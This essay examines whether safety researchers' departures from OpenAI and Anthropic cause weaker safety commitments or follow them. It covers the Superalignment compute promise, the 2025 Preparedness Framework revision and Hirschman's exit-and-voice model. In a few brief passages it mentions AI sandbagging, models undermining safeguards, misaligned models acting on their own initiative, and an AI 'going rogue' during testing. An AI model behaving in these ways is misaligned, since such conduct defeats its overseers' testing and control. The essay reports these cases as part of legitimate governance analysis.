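# Do Safety Staff Departures Cause Weaker AI Safety Commitments, or Follow Them?

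## Departures, commitments and the question of which came first

When a safety researcher leaves an AI company and the company weakens one of its safety policies within weeks, some observers conclude that the company did so because the person defending the policy had left. Others conclude that the researcher learned of the change before the public did and left because of it.

Few people dispute that safety staff have left AI companies and that companies have weakened their safety commitments. The disagreement that matters here is about whether one causes the other. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have each had high-profile resignations tied to safety concerns in recent years, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). In July 2026, outside reviewers working for the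 Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and its reviewers largely share its worries, so their judgments are open to dispute.

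### Staff, commitments and weakenings

Safety staff are employees whose job is to study, test for or limit the harms of a developer's AI systems. Other employees sometimes resign over safety too, and the difference affects what a resignation can show. When a product engineer quits in protest over safety, the company does not lose anyone who wrote, tested or defended its safety policy.

A commitment is anything a developer has said it will do for safety. It may be a clause in a written policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It may be a promise of resources. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for resourcing the safety work it requires. A standing team also counts.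 The first version of that framework listed Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much more capable than people, among those that would recommend safeguards. Release practices count too. Anthropic (2026) promised that for every future frontier model clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5, it would write a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Weakening means making a commitment narrower or less binding, removing it, or failing to honour it while its text stands. Anthropic narrowed a commitment in May 2025, when it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one tier of its security rules had to guard against. OpenAI's April 2025 revision "deprioritized" the safety drills that the first version had assigned to a named team. An example of a small failure is Anthropic's disclosure in October 2024 that it had finished a round of model tests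 three days after its three-month deadline. The company judged the risk minimal, which seems right, but it lengthened the interval to six months in the same update, so the breach preceded the change in the text.

Developers usually present such changes as improvements. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against insiders, and OpenAI argued that continuous adversarial testing was more durable than drills. Either argument may be sound. "Weakening" here describes the change to the promise, whatever its effect on actual risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, concluded that some commitments appear to have weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat when a company publishes no log of its changes.

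Companies sometimes strengthen their safety commitments too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a body outside its management the power to request external reviews of its risk reports. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A policy change soon after a departure therefore does not always weaken a company's commitments.

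### How a safety framework works and who can change it

A developer's most formal safety commitments are in its safety framework, a published policy on how it will test for and respond to severe risks. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. On the account that Stelling and colleagues use, the core of a good framework is a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a given level of dangerous capability, the developer must have matching protection in place or stop. OpenAI's framework has such a rule for cyberattacks. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

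Many clauses are much looser than that. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers found phrases like "may consider" attached to decisions as large as pausing development. Loose wording makes it hard to tell when a commitment weakened, because a company can do less without changing the text.

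Safety frameworks have some legal force. Companies can use them to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. But the developer still writes the framework and can amend it.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

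At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. A safety and security committee handles board-level oversight. OpenAI made this committee independent of management, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, in its *Update on safety and security practices*. Since May 2026, the company has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) introduced it as an explanation of how its practices meet new legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Under the new framework, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the general counsel and several others may propose updates, and the legal department runs the process.

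Most safety staff in these arrangements can argue, draft and advise, but cannot veto. Under OpenAI's text, leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster" and whose members leadership appoints for one-year terms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to an exception, with a formal part in proposing any change. So when an ordinary safety researcher leaves, the company mainly loses that person's influence over drafts and meetings, not a vote. That influence could still be considerable, but any explanation that rests on it has to assume that the people with votes were listening to safety staff.

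### Decision dates and announcement dates

A change to a safety commitment has a decision date, when people inside the company settle it, and an announcement date, when the public learns of it. Cause should be judged by the decision date, because safety staff either fail to prevent the decision or react against it, and the matter is normally closed by the time of the announcement.

Suppose a company decides on a weaker policy on 1 March, a researcher who argued against it resigns on 15 March, and the company publishes the new policy on 1 April. Outsiders see the resignation first and may well infer that losing the researcher made the change possible, although the company had already decided. If the company had instead decided on 25 March, after the researcher left, the public record would be identical.

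Outsiders usually know when a company published a change to its safety commitments, but not when it decided on the change. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect and record what changed, but the policy does not require it to say when the board approved the text. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of making them, so publication can come up to a month after the change.

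The companies' own pages occasionally show the gap between an internal decision and the public change. Anthropic released a revised policy on reporting breaches to its staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives 19 February as the date the company set one of its safety goals, five days before the rewritten policy that introduced such roadmaps took effect. These lags run from days to weeks, about as long as the interval between a departure and a policy change that observers are trying to interpret. The lag is probably longer for a contested rewrite, because someone has to draft it and others have to be persuaded.

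Even a reliable approval date would leave some doubt about which came first, because a researcher may read an early draft and resign over its direction before the board votes. People also often decide to leave well before they tell anyone. The public tends to learn the dates of these drafts and private decisions only when someone who was there discloses them.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for how people respond to decline in an organisation come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who think the organisation is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Managers can see from exit alone that something is wrong, but they learn what it is when members object.

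Hirschman thought people object less when leaving is easy and more when it is hard. Loyal members put up with decline for longer and use the time to try to reverse it, especially if they have some prospect of being heard. Their delay in leaving makes it harder to infer cause from the order of events. A researcher might object to one weakened commitment, stay for months in the hope of undoing the change, give up, and leave just before the company announces another. The resignation would then seem to have led to the second change, although it was a late response to the first.

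His best-known example is a state school in decline. The parents who care most about quality notice first and move their children to private schools. These parents could also have explained exactly what was going wrong and would have pressed the school to fix it. The school loses its most useful critics, has no financial reason to improve, and stays bad. Safety staff at an AI developer resemble those parents because they notice early when safety work slackens and know enough to object in detail.

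Hirschman's model of exit and voice needs some adjustment for workplaces, because managers have authority over employees that a shop does not have over its customers. An employee who objects may also look disloyal, so loyal staff sometimes keep quiet. Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. In 1993 Hirschman discussed the example of East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

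Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the conduct of AI companies. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, stayed and replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, identified this public support from key remaining staff as the difference from earlier resignations. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #81* that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to it. A resignation like this removes one person from internal discussions but may lead others to speak out more.

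### Three explanations and what depends on them

The erosion explanation is that commitments weaken because the people who defended them have left. With fewer colleagues to challenge a draft or insist on a promised test, managers find it easier to drop the promise.

One explanation is that safety staff leave in protest because the company has already weakened or broken a commitment. Even then, the departure may become public first, since staff can know of a decision before the company announces it.

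The common-cause explanation is that a third factor, such as competition between developers, produces both the departures and the weaker commitments. Pressure to release quickly makes commitments harder to keep and safety jobs more frustrating, so both can happen without one causing the other.

All three explanations should be compared against coincidence. Companies lose staff all the time, and Anthropic alone published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so some departures will fall close to some revision by chance. The erosion and protest explanations can also both be true, in sequence. In Hirschman's school example, decline drives out the attentive parents, and their absence allows further decline. Similarly, weaker commitments at an AI developer could prompt departures that make the next weakening easier.

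The remedy depends on which came first. If commitments weaken mainly because safety staff leave, it helps to keep those staff in place, with enough standing to object and protection when they do. If staff mostly leave in protest, efforts to retain them come too late, because the decision they object to has already been made. It would then help to constrain the decision itself, for instance by requiring the consent of a body that management does not control. California's fines only partly do this, because they punish breaches of the framework in force, and a developer can amend the framework first.

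If the same pressure causes both departures and weaker commitments, neither keeping staff nor making commitments binding would do much. Staff who stay would work under that pressure too, and a company that binds itself alone may lose ground to rivals that do not. A remedy would have to change the incentives for all developers, most obviously through law. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

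## The view that losing advocates lets commitments erode

Each time a company prepares a model for release, most clauses in its safety framework take up resources such as staff time and computing power, or delay the release. Someone is therefore likely to propose trimming them at every revision, often for respectable reasons. On the erosion view, a clause survives because someone in the discussion knows what it is for and will argue for it. Once the people who used to object have left, the clause can be dropped even if nobody has turned against safety.

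### From a departure to a weaker clause

The process starts when a senior person leaves and the team loses their access to executives and a reputation that made objections hard to ignore, as well as their work. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his job as head of Preparedness, the team that tested its models for catastrophic risks. A former senior employee later said that Mądry had for a time been the only person in a safety role there with any real power. That is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, a single reassignment removed most of the influence that safety staff had in internal arguments.

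The post may then stay empty or lose rank. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Mądry and stepped down in late March 2025 to work on healthcare applications. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had put all governance of this work under its Safety Advisory Group and spread the remaining work across several teams. This could be an improvement, since a committee can outlast any one member, but it also meant no single senior person had the job of noticing when the company wasn't keeping a promise. OpenAI later advertised for a new head to carry out the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*, which suggests the company wanted one person in charge again.

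When a safety post is vacant or downgraded, a weaker draft of a commitment meets less resistance. Most safety staff have no veto, so their influence depends on someone being willing to speak up. In his farewell message of October 2024, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work), wrote that some colleagues were sad to see him go because he was often willing to raise concerns. Brundage thought they were assuming that speaking up was risky and that only some people could do it. He told them they overestimated the risk. But if staff believe that only a few colleagues can safely object, losing one of them may silence others too.

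Knowledge of why a clause exists also fades, and people cannot defend a promise they do not know about. Another former OpenAI employee said that details of safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell, even from inside, what the company had promised, whether it had followed through and who was working on it.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on this step. It traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked each change against the company's own account of the revision. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes under a strict standard, and 30% under a lenient one that gave credit for naming the general area of a change. Gaps of roughly this kind would be expected if the people writing the accounts did not know everything that had changed. But forgetting should affect weakenings and strengthenings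 about equally, and the accounts missed 70% of weakenings compared with 52% of strengthenings. Lost knowledge is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and companies may be readier to report changes that reflect well on them. The study did not measure staffing, and a language model did the first pass of coding, though repeated runs largely agreed.

The last step is that departures can change the balance of opinion among the people who remain. Suppose a company has 30 safety staff, of whom 15 would object to dropping a certain test, and 14 of the 30 leave. If the leavers are a random selection, about eight of the remaining 16 would still object. If 12 of the leavers are objectors, only three of the 16 would. The team shrinks by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the objectors go from half the team to a small minority. People who stay may also shift toward the views of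 their remaining colleagues.

### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left. Those who had gone included the co-founder John Schulman and researchers such as Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated. He described people "individually giving up" as the company moved toward products.

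He also said that, among those who stayed, people whose main concern was AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". There was a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and the communications and lobbying staff had more say over what was fit to publish. He warned of groupthink too, since what counts as a reasonable opinion inside a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. He was therefore not surprised that AI companies concluded it would be good for humanity if they won the race. He was describing something close to the last step of the erosion argument, which he had watched from inside.

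Kokotajlo's estimate is limited because he had left the company four months earlier and said he could not speak to the reasons behind every resignation. He also told Goldman that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, so a headcount is an imperfect measure of how much safety work continued.

His chronology supports the erosion explanation less clearly than his description of the people who stayed does. He dated the decisive change to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then quickly took him back, and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. "There was no turning back after that," he said, though he had no access to the private discussions. The staff exits he counted came later. If he is right, the advocates with board votes went first, the remaining advocates lost influence, and many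 of them then left. That sequence supports the erosion explanation for the board, but the researchers' departures look more like a result of the change than its cause.

### What changed in OpenAI's framework in April 2025

OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, with version 2 on 15 April 2025. The revision is a good test of the erosion explanation because many of the company's senior safety staff had left or changed jobs in the preceding year.

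| Date | Person | Post | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Co-leads of the Superalignment team | Left the company |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | Head of Preparedness | Moved to research on AI reasoning |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | Co-founder and alignment lead | Left for Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Left the company |
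| November 2024 | Lilian Weng | Safety lead | Left the company |
| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness | Moved to healthcare work |

Mądry, Schulman and Weng were among the senior staff OpenAI appointed to its Safety and Security Committee when it created the committee in May 2024. Less senior staff had also left, including the safety researcher Steven Adler, whose departure Fortune (2025) reported in January.

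In 2023 OpenAI set a flat rule that it would deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The most discussed clause in version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and the clause makes its standard depend in part on how its least careful competitor behaves.

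Version 2 also loosened the rules on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow body of material. In 2023 OpenAI said it would fine-tune versions of its models for a particular kind of misuse and test them without safeguards, to see the most harm an attacker could do with them. Version 2 still requires tests on a model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, but it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers might do if the company plans to release the model's weights. These are the numbers that define the model, and anyone could use them to retrain it once they were released.

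A footnote covers models that OpenAI makes from an earlier one by fine-tuning or distillation (training one model to imitate another). If the earlier model fell below the "High" danger threshold, OpenAI will ordinarily take no additional safety measures for the new one unless it has reason to believe capability has risen significantly. This is sensible for small updates, but it means somebody has to suspect such a rise before the fuller process starts.

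The timing of tests became less definite. The 2023 rule required OpenAI to test continually, including during training and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. Under version 2, OpenAI tests mainly around deployments, and it selects a checkpoint to test during development if its forecasts justify doing so.

OpenAI also changed the list of dangers it tracks. It removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a new tier of "Research Categories", which it studies but does not treat as triggers for the full set of safeguards. In 2023, a model that helped an expert develop a novel biological threat would have counted as High. In version 2, the High threshold covers help to novices with known threats, and help to experts counts only at the Critical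 level, for highly dangerous novel threats.

Other parts became stricter. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks had required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects. It now requires this only for many well-defended critical systems, so a model would reach it sooner. AI self-improvement became a separate tracked category, and OpenAI must halt development if a model reaches the Critical level in it, as it must for cyberattacks. OpenAI also separated safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative. It required safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The new research categories include undermining safeguards and sandbagging, where a model performs differently under test than in real use.

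OpenAI gave reasons for much of this. It was releasing better models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep pace. It expected models to be capable of real harm soon, which would make reliable safeguards more important than measurement alone. It argued that many persuasion problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. That definition requires the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On nuclear weapons, it said that fissile material is hard to get and that the subject is hard to study outside classified settings. It said the requirement to stay more protective than a careless rival was meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

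These reasons are at least coherent, and a company that still had all its safety leaders might have found some of them persuasive. Adler, who had left OpenAI by then, said he was happy overall that it had updated the framework, but criticised it for "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping the promised tests on fine-tuned models.

Adler's objection is among the better evidence here that commitments erode when their advocates leave. Adler knew of the promise and would have defended it, but had left before the company published the change, and so could object only in public and afterwards. The objection does not show that the company would have kept the clause had Adler stayed, or that nobody inside raised the same point.

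The pattern of changes fits the erosion explanation less well. If losing particular advocates had weakened the framework, the parts covering the subjects they cared about should have weakened most. Sutskever and Leike cared about controlling highly capable AI, and that part of the framework mostly grew after they left. Autonomous replication lost its tracked status, but self-improvement gained that status, and the safeguards against misaligned models became more detailed.

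### Who drafted version 2

Some safety staff were evidently still at the company when it wrote the weaker text, which contradicts the simplest form of the erosion explanation. David Robinson was the main drafter of version 2, according to a Chinese news report on his resignation, *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026). When he resigned in autumn 2026, he was in charge of safety transparency in Safety Systems, the part of OpenAI that tests models and designs safeguards. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) also places him on the safety team.

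He left with a public warning in an essay for *The Atlantic*, arguing that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants, with their layers of backup and slow, careful planning. The passages quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) concern the company's pace and care, and do not mention the drafting of the framework. Still, the writer of that essay seems to care about safety, so if the report about the drafting is right, a safety advocate drafted the framework.

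The report describes Robinson's job in 2026, about a year and a half after version 2 came out, so he may have held a different post when he wrote that version. His views may also have hardened since then, particularly after OpenAI failed to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, which he cited in the essay. But he was not the only safety person involved. In April 2025 the company's spokesperson said that Candela, then the head of Preparedness, had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new framework. Under the 2023 text, the Preparedness team was responsible for maintaining the document.

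Candela helped write the looser framework while he was still head of Preparedness. He gave up the post about three weeks before publication, so his departure from the role cannot explain the looser clauses unless someone added them in those last weeks. Anyone looking only at the public dates would miss this, because they show him leaving the post before the framework appeared.

A defender of the erosion explanation can reply that executives approve the policy, so its drafters learn what they will accept and write accordingly. After Leike, Sutskever and Mądry left their posts, Robinson and Candela may have had less backing for a demanding text than they would have had a year earlier. Leadership may even have removed stricter clauses that the two proposed. This is plausible, and it would support a weaker version of the explanation, in which losing senior allies limits what the remaining advocates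 can achieve.

However, no public evidence shows that it happened. It is equally plausible that Robinson and Candela thought the changes were right, or thought them worth accepting in exchange for the stricter clauses on self-improvement and misaligned models. Successive drafts with dates and comments would distinguish these possibilities. Version 2 alone shows that a safety framework can weaken while safety staff are writing it, but not whether their departed colleagues would have made it stronger.

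### Teams that ended with their leaders

OpenAI has also closed at least three standing safety teams at about the time their leaders left or changed jobs. Superalignment closed in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike left, and AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment closed later. The close timing makes these cases look simpler than that of the framework.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage recounts that he spent more than six years at the company and led its Policy Research team and then AGI Readiness. AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were to manage very capable AI. He resigned in October 2024, chiefly to work and publish more independently, and announced in the same message that the team would break up. Its economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, its other members to various teams, and some of its projects to Mission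 Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building.

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher and close colleague of Brundage, resigned soon afterwards. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reports that Brundage's exit prompted her to leave, and describes the team's end as a result of his resignation.

This is the strongest case for erosion in OpenAI's record. Brundage left, OpenAI dissolved his team instead of replacing him, and another advocate later left too. The team had existed to give unwelcome advice. Its closure could also have been routine, since small advisory teams often form around one person, and when that person leaves, the manager has to find a new leader or move the staff. Brundage was working with Achiam to transfer projects, so some of the work was meant to continue. It is also unclear whether OpenAI decided to dissolve the team because he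 was leaving, or whether he knew when he resigned that it had a poor future.

Mission Alignment lasted sixteen months. OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that it had disbanded the team and moved its leader, Achiam, to a new post of chief futurist, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), which described the post's responsibilities as undefined. Unlike in the AGI Readiness case, Achiam left the company only after the team had closed, so his departure cannot have caused the closure.

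His case and Mądry's pose a problem for the erosion explanation. When an advocate resigns, the company loses someone it may have wanted to keep, and that loss can itself cause a commitment to weaken. But if management reassigns an advocate and a commitment then weakens, the same priorities could explain both, although the advocate's absence may have made the weakening easier. Of the seven people in the table above, two changed jobs inside OpenAI. Candela presented his move as his own choice, while OpenAI removed Mądry from his role.

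The most recent case is OpenAI's Preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported in August 2026 that the company had broken up the team, which OpenAI denied. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had moved safety back into its research organisation in July, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as it did so, so neither the reorganisation nor his exit clearly came first. Achiam had also left by then.

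### Losses that no policy caused

In all these cases, the advocates may have left because of the company's direction, so a weaker commitment afterwards could reflect that direction rather than their absence. To isolate the effect of their absence, researchers would need cases where advocates left for reasons unrelated to anything the company was doing.

Finance researchers have found such cases on company boards. In *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010), Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen studied how share prices changed when independent directors, who are board members without close ties to management, died suddenly. These directors did not leave in protest, and management did not remove them. Because investors could not have anticipated the deaths, the change in share price when the news arrived is a reasonable estimate of how much more investors thought the director was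 worth to the company than a likely replacement. Prices fell by 0.85% on average.

That is a small percentage, but it is large for one part-time board member, and it supports the general claim that losing a person whose job is to check management can do harm by itself. It supports the erosion explanation only indirectly, because share prices reflect what investors expect to earn. A safety commitment may well cost investors money, so losing its defender could raise the price. One researcher's absence also probably matters less than a director's, since directors vote and most safety staff can only advise. But the study may understate the effect of departures from AI companies, because people who resign over safety are probably the most worried members of their group, which isn't true of directors who die suddenly, and several may leave within a few months.

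## The view that staff leave in protest at decisions already taken

On the protest view, executives first weaken a commitment or let a promise lapse without a formal decision. Safety staff find out and object. If the objections fail, some keep arguing for weeks or months, until one decides it is no use, leaves, and perhaps tells the public why. The resignation is then a sign of the weakening but does not cause it.

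When objections succeed, nobody needs to resign and the public usually hears nothing. The resignations that outsiders can study therefore come mostly from arguments the objectors lost, which probably makes objecting look more futile than it is. OpenAI executives, for example, once discussed raising money by making governments compete to fund the company. They dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, according to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says he was not serious about the idea.

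Farrow and Marantz also describe an early argument that ended in departures. While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the charter clause under which OpenAI might stop competing with another developer and start helping it. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. After further quarrels, Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic. Amodei now runs a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but if his account is accurate, the clause lost its force before the people who had defended it left.

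### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means computing power) to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Farrow and Marantz say the promise could have been worth more than a billion dollars. Leike commented at the time that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

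The wording gave OpenAI considerable latitude in how it kept the promise. OpenAI committed the computing power to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably have counted other teams' work. The 20% applied to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total whenever OpenAI acquired more chips.

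OpenAI also gave no schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never told the team how to interpret the 20% figure. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

These readings imply very different amounts of computing power. If OpenAI's total in July 2023 is counted as 100 units, the team would have had 20 units in the first year on the most generous reading, 5 on the even one, and 1 or 2 on the slowest. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. If they meant a share of a later, larger total, the team would have had somewhat more than 1 or 2 units. For example, if the total had doubled, the team would have had 2 to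 4 units, which is still less than the 5 units of the even reading.

On the slowest reading of OpenAI's promise, most of the computing power was not due until the fourth year, so the company had not yet broken the promise when the team's leaders left in May 2024. But when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She would have had little reason to say that if she expected OpenAI to deliver most of the computing power in 2026 or 2027. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's leadership had given up on the promise before Leike left.

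Leike later told Farrow and Marantz that the announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If safety researchers stayed at OpenAI partly because of the promise, they had less reason to stay once they saw the company would not keep it.

### When the team's requests began to fail

Kahn's report for *Fortune*, published on 21 May 2024, drew on about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that the team's allocation never came close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still produced research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker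 AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held up its more ambitious ideas.

The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Farrow and Marantz reported a similar shortage two years later, and one researcher told them that most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. The two investigations may have shared some sources, but it seems unlikely that both are wrong about the shortage.

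Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started, which affects which explanation the case supports. Five of them said that access to compute got worse after the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, lost his board seat and never returned to work, although he formally remained an employee until May. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If they are right, the team's position worsened partly because it had lost its most powerful advocate, as the erosion explanation predicts. However, the team lost him in November, six months before the public learned of his resignation.

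One source disagreed, saying the shortage had affected the team from the beginning. If so, OpenAI was already failing to keep its promise while Sutskever was chief scientist and a board member, so his absence cannot explain the original failure. Murati's reported remark fits this account. Both accounts could be true if the team was short of compute from the start and fell further behind after November. In both accounts, the shortage began before Leike resigned.

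### What Leike and Sutskever said

Both resignations were public by Wednesday 15 May 2024, when Fortune (2024) published a post listing them among four recent safety departures. Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May, according to CNN (2024), and he explained his resignation in a public thread on Friday 17 May.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His thread closely matches the protest explanation because it describes a long disagreement and failed objections, and gives a public reason for leaving. Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account of the compute shortages. But Leike did not name a specific decision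 or give a date, and "core priorities" could cover much more than the broken promise.

Sutskever's departure is weaker evidence of protest. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he said in his farewell post he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He named no decision that he objected to. At a trial two years later, he testified that he had spent a year gathering evidence that Altman was dishonest (*Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, The Star, 2026). He called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. So he had serious objections long before he left, and he had acted on them by helping to remove Altman. But they concerned Altman's honesty, and he then expressed regret and voted to reinstate him. His testimony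 makes protest more plausible than his farewell post did, but it doesn't connect his exit to any particular commitment.

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib made the fullest contemporary argument that staff left in protest. He argued that they gave up what was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI to work, because OpenAI had the most capable systems to study and was where someone could raise the alarm. People who believed what Leike and Kokotajlo said they believed, he reasoned, would leave only if the company had really abandoned its support for safety work. He thought it unlikely that the team had simply become obsolete, since both its leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

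The argument is good evidence that the staff who left were sincere, but it doesn't show that they could have had only one reason to go, because OpenAI was not the only place to do this work. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month and continued similar research there, so he could have left over a smaller disappointment than Salib supposed.

### What ended after they left

Bloomberg reported on the day of Leike's thread that OpenAI had dissolved the team, as Goldman and Kahn noted. According to Kahn, the company told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was reassigning them.

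The broken compute promise and the loss of the team need different explanations. OpenAI had failed to provide the compute before either leader's resignation became public, and Leike gave the shortage as one of his reasons for leaving. But OpenAI closed the team, which was also a standing commitment, only after both leaders had left, as the erosion explanation would predict. Sutskever still thought in 2026 that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, so he would presumably have opposed closing it.

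The speed of the closure makes it less clear that the departures caused it. OpenAI could have decided within a day or two to break up a team that had lost both its leaders, or it could have planned the change for weeks, in which case Leike may have known about it when he resigned. OpenAI has not said when it made the decision.

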